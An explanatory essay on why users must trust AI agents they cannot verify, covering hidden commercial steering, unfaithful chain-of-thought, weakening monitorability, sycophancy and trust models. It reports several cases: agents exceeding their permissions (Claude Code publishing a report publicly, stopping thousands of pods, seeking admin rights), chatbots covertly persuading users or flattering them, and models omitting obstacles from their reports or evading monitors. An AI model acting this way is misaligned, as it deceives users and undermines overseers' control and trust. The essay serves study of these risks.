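# Why users must trust AI agents they cannot fully check, and what design can do about it

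## Why users cannot see what an agent is doing

Chatbots, recommender systems and virtual assistants are software agents, which are programs that pursue goals on a person's behalf. A chatbot answers questions and drafts text. A recommender decides which films or products a customer sees first. An assistant plans routes or orders goods, and newer ones can work through a long task alone. People give agents these jobs to save time, but they get little information about how the agent arrived at its result. Users therefore run some risk that the agent has misread their wishes or served someone else's.

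*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2021) gives the example of a customer who tells an online shop's virtual sales agent what she needs. The agent recommends product A from company X over product B from company Y. It may do so because A suits her best, because A costs more, or because the shop has a preferential relationship with X. It may also have left out something about A's quality. The recommendation reads the same in every case. To tell the cases apart, she would need the agent's source code, the specifications of the alternatives and knowledge of the dealings between the shop and the manufacturers, none of which an ordinary shopper has.

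The shop here is the provider, the company that builds or runs the agent and sets its goals. Opacity is the user's lack of information about what the agent did, why, and in whose interest. Checking means finding out whether an output or action served the user; researchers often call this "monitoring" or "verification". Each check takes some time, effort or money, an amount game theorists write as ε. Reliance is acting on the output, whatever the user believes about it, so a customer who buys A with misgivings still relies on the agent. She overrelies if she accepts a recommendation that is wrong or against her interest. Her reliance is calibrated if it rises and falls with the agent's actual reliability.

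In a face-to-face sale, the cost of checking, ε, is small because the customer can look over the goods and count her change. Most game-theoretic models have left it out. Han and colleagues argue that ε grew when trade moved online, where buyer and seller are separated by space and time. They argue that agents raise it further, because their workings are less transparent and a designer may even build one to hide relevant information.

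### Four causes of opacity

The word covers at least four different obstacles, and a measure that removes one of them may leave the others untouched.

The people who build a modern chatbot cannot read its computation either. A language model produces text by passing numbers through billions of weights, which training has adjusted bit by bit, and none of those weights can be read as an instruction such as "prefer the cheaper kettle". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters at the launch of the company's GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026 that as models become more capable, "understanding exactly what they can do gets harder" (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). Three days later, he opened an essay on the same subject, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), with a section headed "Intellect we don't fully understand". Sometimes even the text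 that an agent writes for its own use needs explaining. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents that printed excerpts from the agents' working notes beside "plain-language interpretations", presumably because readers could not have followed the originals.

The provider keeps other facts private, such as its ranking rules, its contracts with manufacturers and the standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) shows how little of this reaches the customer. In its experiment, participants browsed a real e-book catalogue and chose a book to keep. Some used an ordinary search page on which the researchers had moved sponsored titles towards the top without saying so. Others talked to a chatbot that showed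 sponsored titles first but described them neutrally, or to one that argued for them. In a further version, the researchers instructed the chatbot to conceal its persuasive intent, and participants could not see that instruction even though they could read the whole conversation.

Publishing the ranking rules would not always help, because a provider can influence the recommendation before any ranking takes place. Suppose a platform earns a commission on a laptop with an excellent battery. Its assistant asks the shopper whether battery life matters, and she truthfully says yes. It never asks about weight, which matters more to her. The component that makes the final recommendation has no information about the commission and picks the sponsored laptop based on her answers. If she asks why, the reasons she gets are accurate. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines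 this mechanism in a synthetic test and explicitly makes no claim about the welfare of actual consumers. The e-book study also used a setup that researchers had constructed. The two studies show that commercial influence can stay hidden from the shopper, but they don't show how often real providers use it.

A third obstacle is that the user may lack the skill or time to judge what she is shown. Experiments in *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) gave language models descriptions of fictional brands that cited invented clinical trials and fake endorsements by dermatologists, and the invented claims were effective at swaying the models' recommendations. To check a claim that a cream has clinical support, a shopper would have to search the journals, make sure the study is missing and not just hard to find, and know enough to tell a good trial from a bad one, which is a lot of work for a jar of cream.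 She can face this problem even if nobody at the provider meant her any harm. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about counterfeit goods and about fake reviews, which language models can now write cheaply and plausibly. Buyers now have to check the reviews that were supposed to save them the trouble of checking the seller.

Finally, the agent may act where the user is not looking. A driver who follows an assistant's directions never learns how long the other road would have taken. Longer tasks are harder still to check. OpenAI claims, in figures that Bensinger relays, that Astra finished a job search in 2 minutes 51 seconds that takes five hours without it. A user who wanted to know which vacancies it had passed over might have to spend the five hours herself. In practice she reads the agent's own summary, and summaries leave things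 out. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's published safety report on two models from November 2026, which found them "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. The consequences of an agent's choice may also arrive long afterwards. Someone who lets an assistant choose her insurance, for example, finds out what the policy excludes when she first makes a claim.

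A regulator can order a shop to disclose its commercial ties, but no order can make a neural network's weights readable. Disclosure also doesn't help customers who don't have time to study it.

### What the seller knows and the buyer does not

Han and colleagues cite the economist George Akerlof on the general problem of a seller who knows more than the buyer. In his 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", American slang for bad used cars, he asked what happens when owners know the quality of their cars and buyers do not.

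Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of the best cars won't sell at that price, so the average quality of the cars for sale drops. Buyers then offer less, and the owners of the next-best cars stop selling too. In Akerlof's example, quality x is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at x and a buyer values it at 1.5x, so every sale would leave both better off. At a price p, only owners whose cars have a quality below p will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which a buyer values at 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p, less than the asking price. This is true at any price in the range, so no cars are sold.

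Recommendations are like used cars in that buyers may be unable to judge their quality. If users cannot tell an honest ranking from a slanted one, a provider that spends money on honesty cannot charge for it, while a competitor earns extra by selling placement. Competition alone will then not reward the honest provider, and may drive it out.

The analogy to Akerlof's used-car market has limits. Someone who buys a lemon usually finds out within weeks, but the driver with the slow route may never find out. However, most people buy a used car only every few years, while they use the same agent daily and can learn from its record if they check some of it. The larger difference is that Akerlof's seller knows the car, while a provider knows its contracts and instructions but may know only a little more than the customer about the model's computation. No warranty or disclosure rule can make a company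 reveal information it does not have.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Users can ask an agent to explain what it did. In a paper first circulated in 2020, Han and colleagues assumed that "artificial agents have limited capacity to explain their action compared to humans", which was a fair description of assistants at the time. A current chatbot, asked why it made a recommendation, will immediately produce several well-organised paragraphs. Checking whether they are true is still much harder than getting them, and a fluent but false explanation may leave the user worse informed than no explanation would.

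Research on this question focuses on the chain of thought, the text in which a "reasoning" model works through a problem before it answers. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, reports that users tend to assume these steps show how the model reached its answer, and it collects a good deal of evidence against that assumption. In one earlier experiment it describes, researchers shuffled the options in multiple-choice questions. The order changed the models' answers, but their logical-sounding justifications never mentioned the order.

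A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the computation the model performed. Davies and Bearman list three ways it can fail. The model may have already reached its answer, so that the text only rationalises it. The model may need to generate text to compute, even though the words do not describe the computation. Or the wording may carry content hidden from an ordinary reader. Each failure needs its own test. Researchers can plant a hint and see whether the text mentions it, alter the reasoning and see whether the answer gets worse, or paraphrase the reasoning and see whether performance drops.

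Most of the well-known figures on how faithfully models explain their answers come from tests with planted hints. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, slipped hints into test questions. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that when a hint affected the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek's R1 39%. The article also reports an objection from Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, who showed in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them by name. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. The low percentages therefore probably overstate the problem, though by how much depends on the model and on which measure one trusts.

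In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested models in a situation closer to that of an assistant with access to its user's files. They wrote 100 scenarios in which a person's leanings might influence the answer, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They added a clue about the user to each scenario, for example that she was liberal or conservative, or an expert or a novice. The clue appeared either in the user's message or in material that a software tool returned to the model. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails or browser history, from which the model had to infer the leaning. This produced 5,000 prompts with a clue and 100 without. Fifteen models with publicly downloadable weights answered every prompt three times.

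A separate AI model then judged the results. It read the reasoning without the answer, to see whether the text stated a decision to tailor the reply, and the answer without the reasoning, to see whether the reply followed the user's leaning. Gema and colleagues counted a case only if the same model had taken no firm position on that scenario without the clue. They were after the rate of silent tailoring, which is

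silent tailoring = (share of answers that follow the clue) × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision).

For example, if half of all answers followed the clue and the reasoning recorded the decision in 60% of those, the rate would be 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%.

Answers followed the clue about the user's leaning 43% to 58% of the time across the four combinations of source (tool or user message) and form (raw material or summary). All fifteen models recorded the decision to follow the clue in their reasoning less often when it came through a tool than when it came from the user, and less often for raw material than for a summary. The gap between tool and user message ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. Tailoring an answer without recording it in the reasoning was 3 to 21 percentage points more common when the clue came through a tool. Difficulty reading the clues does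 not explain this well, because the eleven models that took a separate reading test each identified the user's leaning correctly more than 80% of the time.

Instructing models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source helped only in some cases. The instruction narrowed the gap in silent tailoring between clues from a tool and clues in the user's message on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent tailoring to the user's own messages increased. Gema and colleagues also had another AI model, GPT-5.6-Luna, read the transcripts and score how far each answer had catered to the user. Given one transcript with tailoring and one without, it would rank them correctly a little over seven times in ten, compared with five by chance. Access to the reasoning improved this slightly for clues in the user's message but not detectably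 for clues from a tool.

A second AI judge found more acknowledged decisions for every model, so the absolute levels are uncertain, although the pattern held. The test shows which influences appear in the reasoning, but not what caused the answer. An answer that suits the user's own leaning may also be exactly what she wanted. The pattern still matters for the sales agent, because the reasoning most often omits influence from emails, browsing records and retrieved documents, which an assistant handles out of its user's sight. Gema and colleagues did not test whether a manufacturer's preference that arrived by the same route would go unrecorded as often.

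*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), however, cites work in which reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right, alongside other work in which models kept generating steps long after they had settled on an answer. If faithfulness depends on this need, it matters how much current models need their written reasoning, and developers' reports are discouraging. OpenAI said in its safety report on GPT-6 Astra that the set of tasks the model can complete with no chain of thought "is greatly expanded", as Davies and Bearman note. Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models, but maintained that the model's reasoning remained legible and informative.

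OpenAI's fullest statement on this dates from November 2026. The company uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. In an example from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports on two indirect measures of monitorability: how much a model can do without written reasoning, and how far it can control what its reasoning contains. Better text prediction and some changes of architecture increased what models could do without written reasoning. Training by reward and training on text from other models could increase their control over its contents. The paper concludes that "models will become harder to monitor through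 their CoT" (chain of thought) as the company builds more intelligent systems.

They call both stand-ins imperfect, and a model's ability to disguise its reasoning does not prove that it does so in ordinary use. Инк, a Russian business magazine that covered the study, adds that in some trials the models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past a monitor. OpenAI had said in September that its worrying findings on Astra came largely from tests in which staff instructed the model to evade monitoring. All of this is a company's account of its own products. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, also states that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

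Cost also discourages providers from using models that are easier to monitor. According to Инк, OpenAI's earlier research found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor, but the long text takes more computing, and a provider with millions of requests a day pays for that extra computing on each one.

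Unlike these researchers, customers usually can't read the raw reasoning. Davies and Bearman mention two reasons for developers to withhold it from the public. Competitors could train their own models on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer omits. They recommend giving access only to vetted outsiders. A shopper who asks why the agent chose A therefore gets more generated text and has even less to check it against than the researchers did.

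### Acting without full information

She can still buy the kettle, and most people would. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann gave the classic account of why this is reasonable in *Trust and Power*, published in English in 1979. As Perret and colleagues summarise him, people use trust to avoid working out the likelihood of every possible outcome of an interaction. That calculation would take more time and effort than most purchases are worth. Trust lets her act without the missing facts about company X, but she accepts the risk that the other side will exploit her.

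Perret and colleagues therefore define trusting an agent as checking it less often once it has built up a good record, which an observer can judge from behavior alone. Earlier game-theoretic work had typically equated trust with a high level of cooperation. Under Perret and colleagues' definition, a customer trusts a sales agent if she stops comparing prices after ten good recommendations, but not if she keeps looking up every price, whatever confidence she reports in a survey.

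## How an agent can act against its user's goals

A customer who stops comparing prices after a shop's AI agent makes ten good recommendations will probably miss a bad eleventh. The shop may have taken money to promote the product. The agent's developers may have trained it to win her approval, and people sometimes approve of things that do them no good. Or the agent may have taken a step she would have forbidden while trying to do exactly what she asked. She would have to check something different to catch each of these problems.

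Han and colleagues use game theory to describe such interactions. Cooperating means serving the other party's interest, and defecting means exploiting it. Their sales agent cooperates by offering products that match the preferences a customer revealed in the chat, and defects by pushing a more expensive model or an extra warranty. The customer can also defect by refusing to use the agent and asking for a human adviser, which takes up staff time. Han and colleagues assume that the agent acts on its designer's goals. That assumption fits upselling well, but it fits less well in cases like one at Anthropic, where an agent tried to shut down its own developer's work.

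### Selling to the user

A travel site that earns a commission on one flight can add a line to its chatbot's standing instructions telling it to favour that flight. Wu and colleagues gave 23 leading models a mild instruction of this kind, and most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) set out to reproduce this experiment.

Most of the advertising that large chatbots openly carry is milder. The company sells space next to the answer and promises not to change the answer. *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (Zoltan, 2026) reports that, as of 6 December 2026, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot show ads in the chat and Google puts them into the AI answers in its search engine. Meta instead uses what people tell its Meta AI chatbot to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. Zoltan found no ads in Google's separate Gemini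 app, in Claude or in Perplexity. Gemini may get ads later, though. *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) reports on a Google DeepMind job listing that points to ads based on users' conversations.

OpenAI has published the most detailed rules on ads. It began testing ads in the United States in February 2026 and offered them in 89 countries by October, according to CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*. Only people on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription, see them. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers, carry a "sponsored" label and appear separately from the answer. It does not show ads in conversations about health, mental health or politics, or to accounts it believes belong to people under 18. It matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the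 ads she has responded to before. Advertisers receive only totals, such as how many people clicked. A free user can switch the ads off if she accepts fewer messages a day.

Google marks paid results in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, as sponsored. In October it announced these ads for ten more countries, including India, Australia and Canada. The Romanian article *Google anunță și mai multe reclame în motorul de căutare* reports that in the United States, Google can now show sponsored results at several points in one conversation as the shopper narrows down what she wants. Business Today's *Google’s Search growth slips to 12%* adds that Google plans to put sponsored recommendations inside AI-generated answers, and reports Google's claim that sponsored product listings in AI Mode get more clicks than unpaid ones. Google presents this as a sign that the ads are relevant,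 but better placement could also explain the extra clicks.

AI companies have quickly changed their positions on ads. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling" in October 2024. A year later he was no longer wholly against ads, though he still said that letting companies pay for a higher rank would be "catastrophic", according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads In ChatGPT For Free And Go Users*. Google told reporters in March 2026 that people who connected their other Google apps to AI Mode would see no ads there for the time being. By October it was testing them. Google's help page now makes a distinction that few users will notice. It says that ads will not draw directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library, but Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Coming To AI Mode With Personal Intelligence* quotes it as also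 saying that summaries, excerpts and inferences from connected apps may shape them.

An ad label can become less noticeable even if the rule requiring it doesn't change. ChatGPT's ads first appeared in a shaded box with "sponsored" plainly at the top, but the latest design has no box and puts the word off to one side, according to AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats*. OpenAI told the magazine that people "shouldn't have to guess whether something is an ad". But its ad business gives it a reason to test how small the label can get. By August, ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), and AdExchanger notes that the company had originally forecast $2.4 billion for 2026.

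A user can see whether ads are labeled, but she cannot tell from her screen whether OpenAI keeps its promise that ads do not influence the answers. Testing this would require asking the same questions many times, with and without paying advertisers in the category. Outsiders could compare the free plan with an ad-free one, or a country before and after ads arrived there, although the company may have changed the model in between. OpenAI said in March that early tests had shown no effect on its measures of consumer trust. Those measures track whether users believe the answers are independent, which they would continue to believe if the answers changed in a way they could not see.

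### Do users notice?

The e-book experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* shows what could happen if a provider dropped that promise. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the titles as sponsored, so a reader unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. After the 2,012 participants had chosen, the researchers asked whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, which titles it had favoured. Each participant's detection score is the share of the titles they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no steering.

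| How the shop promoted sponsored titles | Chose a sponsored title | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored titles near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored titles first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and a "Sponsored" label | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

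Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself, but instructing the chatbot to persuade had a large effect, which was about equally strong in all five models tested. The warning and label doubled the detection score, but the fall in sponsored choices from 61.2% to 55.5% could have been due to chance. Concealment reduced the imaginary sponsor's success by about a third, but the chatbot was still far more effective than placement, and very few readers could say what it had promoted.

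Most participants scored zero because they noticed nothing. Only 22.3% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but about 80% of the titles they named were sponsored. The difficulty was in becoming suspicious, and the chatbot's methods help to explain why. It praised the sponsored books, but the conversations that ended in a sponsored choice stood out more for how it treated the unsponsored ones. It added caveats to them or gave them a flat line or two, while its descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. The models chose these methods themselves, so the study cannot prove that the methods caused the choices. If they did, readers needed to look beyond the recommended book and find out what the chatbot had left out about the others.

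Participants could not easily find that out, because the researchers had asked them not to search the web. The detection scores therefore describe people who had only the conversation to rely on. A real shopper can search the web, although the experiment gives little reason to think she would want to. *LLMAdBench* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 179 people by Tang and colleagues, in which users also often failed to recognise personalised ads in a chatbot's answers and sometimes preferred the answers that did not disclose the advertising.

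Steering participants from one popular novel to another did them little harm. The catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s, and every title cost $10 or less. Participants could give up their book for a dollar, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others. When the researchers revealed which titles were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups. The same methods could do a great deal of harm if applied to a loan or a pension, but the study did not test such purchases.

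In the case of the overpriced flight, the user was missing the price of the other flight. *Just Ask for a Table* tested a simple way to get it. Across ten models with publicly downloadable weights, 46.9% of recommendations were for the sponsored flight. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the figure fell to 1.0%, and for two OpenAI models it fell to zero. The method suits purchases that a shopper can compare on facts like price and departure time. It would help less with novels, or with a chatbot instructed to leave rows out of the table.

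### Clicks and approval in place of the user's interest

An agent can serve its user badly even when nobody has paid for the answer. A company cannot directly measure whether a video or a piece of advice was good for someone, so it trains its systems on something that it can count. For recommender systems this is usually engagement: clicks, likes, replies and time spent. A typical feed predicts how likely the user is to do each of these things with a post, and ranks posts by a weighted sum:

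score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + …

Suppose a feed ranks posts by score, with a like counting 1 and a reply counting 10. A helpful post that 20% of readers would like and 1% would reply to scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. An infuriating post that 5% would like and 5% would reply to scores 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, so it ranks above the helpful one. The company can cause this without wanting angry users, just by treating a reply as a sign of value.

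Smitha Milli and colleagues tested such a system on Twitter in early 2023. They compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for each participant with the newest posts from the accounts the participant followed, and asked participants about both. The ranked feed contained more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards political opponents, and participants said these posts made them feel worse about the other side. They did not prefer the political posts it chose for them. When the researchers re-ranked posts by what participants said they wanted, anger and hostility decreased, but the new ranking may also have shown people more of their own side's views.

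Someone may tell a researcher that she wants sober analysis and then spend the evening reading quarrels. Only her answer to the researcher was given on reflection, since her clicks record what caught her attention in the moment. A defender of engagement ranking could argue that people misdescribe their tastes, so what she reads is better evidence of what she wants, but a platform that earns money from her attention has an obvious motive to accept that argument. To notice how the ranking affects what she sees, she would have to look at the posts that the feed held back, for instance by switching to a chronological view for a week if the platform offers one.

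Developers often train chatbots using people's approval as a stand-in for the intended goal. They show people pairs of answers, record which answer each person prefers, and train the model to give answers like the preferred ones. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the model learns to agree, which researchers call sycophancy.

The best-known case began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of it praising bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI said the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. It traced the problem to a combination of changes, including a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The usual tests before release had looked good,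 and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked the model. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive test and trial results.

Later in 2025, Myra Cheng and colleagues reported that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Their experiments had 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. They also rated these replies higher and were more inclined to use the model again, so a developer who trained a model on their ratings would reinforce the harmful flattery.

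*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested whether warning users about a chatbot's flattery protects them from its influence. The study recruited 2,800 people and had those who reported a personal dispute exchange eight turns with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and justified. Participants saw either no banner above the chat, a banner saying only that the chatbot was AI, or a warning about sycophancy, with or without a statement of its social and personal harms. Afterwards they rated the chatbot, how right they felt they had been, and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. Like the e-book readers who saw "Sponsored" labels, the participants who saw warnings were told about the chatbot's leanings but did not correct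 for them.

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that she is right in a quarrel with her sister. A warning about flattery doesn't tell her whether to believe it, because some of the people the chatbot calls right are right. She would need to know what it would have told her sister. She could find out fairly easily by opening a new conversation, describing the dispute from her sister's side and seeing whether the chatbot now agrees with her sister. But she needs some self-doubt to think of this, and a flattering chatbot reduces self-doubt.

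Whether sycophancy counts as a conflict of interest depends on who gains from it. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of the model suggests that the company had not wanted it. Still, users who enjoy an answer tend to come back, and since February 2026 each additional visit by a free user has given OpenAI another chance to show an ad. Even if the 2025 model was an honest mistake, the company now has a financial reason not to look too hard for another.

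### Doing the task by forbidden means

People give agents goals and leave most of the prohibitions unsaid. Someone who asks an assistant to upload a report to a shared drive does not add that it must stay off public websites, because a colleague would not need to be told. When an agent meets an obstacle, it looks for another way to reach the goal, and some of these ways satisfy the words of the request but break conditions that nobody wrote down. The risk grows with what the agent can do, because an agent that can run commands on the user's machines can take a bad step that a text-only chatbot could only suggest.

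Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes three such attempts inside the company. Anthropic's staff use Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes software and runs commands. In one case, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it decided to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.

In another case, during a long-running session, Claude tried to stop processes across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. It had also queued deletions that would have cut off hundreds of the chips on which Anthropic was training models. In the third case, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it tried to use a role with full administrative control over the cloud account. An automated check stopped the actions in all three cases before they took effect,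 and Claude then found a safer way or asked the user.

None of these actions would have benefited anyone, and the leak and the deletions would have hurt Anthropic, which was both user and provider. Claude misjudged what it was allowed to do. It is hard to call these errors of fact, since nothing suggests that Claude mistook the public site for the private drive. Anthropic published the cases in an announcement promoting the check that caught them, so it had reason to pick clear successes. It does not say how often such attempts occur.

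In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety system had flagged, from customers who had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Among flagged sessions in which users approved each action by hand, 6.3% contained harm at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those under an automated check.

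These percentages don't measure how likely an ordinary user's agent is to do serious damage, because they leave out every session that the system did not flag. The comparison between the two groups is also weaker than it looks, since users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work. The 6.3% still shows that harm occurred in some sessions even though a person had the opportunity to refuse each action.

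A user who read Claude's commands before they ran could have seen that the report was going to a public address, that the stop order covered two thousand pods and that the billing role had administrator rights. She would have needed enough technical knowledge to spot these details among many routine ones. In the e-book experiment, however, even an expert user could not have discovered the instruction to promote certain titles.

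Waiting for the result would have worked poorly because a leak cannot be undone. The billing case is worse in one respect, since the user would have opened the billing records, found that everything worked and concluded the agent had done well. The excessive permission would have stayed in the account until someone audited or misused it.

### Conflict of interest or plain error?

Many bad answers have no motive behind them. A language model can hallucinate, which means it produces plausible text that does not match its source. The standard example is Air Canada's chatbot, which told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after he had travelled, although the airline's policy did not allow this. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) notes that a Canadian tribunal held the company responsible in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*,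 even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. To catch the mistake, the customer would have needed a reason to check, and would then have had to find the right page and trust it over the chatbot.

The chatbot had promised him more than the airline wanted to give, so the mistake was evidently not a scheme to raise revenue. Sometimes mistakes arise from the interaction between a sound model and a sensible user. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used leading models to identify medical conditions from described cases. The models did better alone than with their users, who did no better than people relying on their usual sources.

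Ordinary errors should sometimes favour the provider and sometimes not, while a conflict of interest pushes them in the provider's favour. A user cannot tell the two apart from a single answer, and the e-book figures give a rough idea of how many are needed. For a reader who could look up afterwards which titles were sponsored, each sponsored book she chose would count about 3 to 1 in favour of steering (0.612 against 0.2), and each unsponsored one about 2 to 1 against it (0.388 against 0.8). If the chatbot persuaded openly, she would need seven or eight purchases on average before the evidence for steering reached 20 to 1. If it hid its intent, she would need about 27. Actual customers cannot look up the sponsors, and they buy insurance or a laptop far less often than a novel.

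The two causes can also combine. Providers find and fix some mistakes faster than others. If a shop's agent wrongly offers discounts, the shop's accountants will notice within the month. If the agent wrongly leaves out a cheaper product, sales go up and few customers complain. After some years of repairs, the remaining errors could favour the shop even though nobody intended to mislead anyone.

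## The case for checking less once an agent has earned it

A customer could guard against slanted advice and mistakes by checking every recommendation an agent makes. But if checking a recommended kettle takes as long as choosing one herself, the agent saves her no time. Defenders of trust say she should check closely at first, ease off once the agent has a good record, and still check occasionally after that.

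### Delegating without supervising

In *Modelling trust in artificial agents* (2010), the philosopher Mariarosaria Taddeo based her definition of trust on this saving. She was writing mainly about software agents that deal with one another, and she called trust in digital settings "e-trust". On her account, trust is a property of relations such as buying and delegating, rather than a separate relation, and it changes how they work. A buyer who trusts a seller, for example, spends no time checking its reliability beforehand or supervising it afterwards.

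This trust has to rest on evidence. Taddeo's agents calculate another agent's success rate at a task and trust it only if the rate clears a threshold. The threshold must be high enough that delegating the task is a better choice than doing it oneself. An agent can also trust one it has never dealt with if others have rated that agent's past work. However, a record covers only one kind of task. In Taddeo's example, an agent may be good at collecting data about a person's purchases but bad at keeping the data private. Likewise, ten good kettle recommendations are weak evidence that an agent will give good advice on insurance.

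Taddeo also proposed a way to read the level of trust, y, off the share of its resources, x, that the trusting side spends on supervision:

y = (1 − 2x)³

No supervision gives a trust level of 1, using half of one's resources on supervision gives 0, and using all of them gives −1, which she calls distrust. She has no measurements to support the shape of the curve, so it is useful for little more than ranking relationships by how much supervision they involve.

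Her account gets more complicated when she extends it to people. She imagines two bank customers who let their bank pay their bills and never look at the results. One has read reviews, met an employee and seen the bank pay every bill so far. The other picked a bank at random because he did not want to think about it. Both trust the bank, because they delegate without supervising, but only the first has a reason to.

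Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust and control*, had already argued that trusting and checking are not simply opposed. They agree that control excludes strict trust, which is trust in the other party's own willingness and competence. But people often rely on someone because of the controls around them. A shopper may buy from an unfamiliar shop because it offers refunds, when she would not have relied on its good character alone. Control can even increase strict trust by making the other party more willing or more effective. It does require trust in whoever exercises the control, so a shopper who relies on an auditor's seal has to trust the auditor.

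They also distinguish control that discourages a violation from control that limits the damage after one. An occasional check on a sales agent may do both, by giving the provider a reason to behave and ending the losses if the provider does not.

In a later essay, *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly*, Taddeo argues that trust of this kind is a practical necessity. Supervising every run of a machine-learning system would take so much time that using the system would no longer make sense. A society that did not trust its doctors, teachers and drivers would have the same problem. But she also warns against what she calls "trust and forget", in which people stop noticing a technology until it fails badly. Her example is COMPAS, software used in American courts to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend within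 two years, COMPAS had wrongly rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Taddeo therefore wants human oversight to continue for consequential decisions, backed by rules on transparency and liability.

### A game in which checking costs something

How much checking is enough depends on what a check costs, what a betrayal costs and how long the relationship lasts. Han and colleagues put these quantities into a model based on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. In their default version, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. The payoffs in each round are therefore:

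- If both cooperate, each earns 1 (the reward, R).
- If both defect, each earns 0 (the punishment, P).
- If only one cooperates, the cooperator earns −1 (the "sucker's payoff", S) and the defector earns 2 (the temptation, T).

In a single round, a player scores higher by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 2 instead of 1 if the other cooperates and 0 instead of −1 if the other defects. Two players who both reason this way score 0 each, although they would have scored 1 each if both had cooperated.

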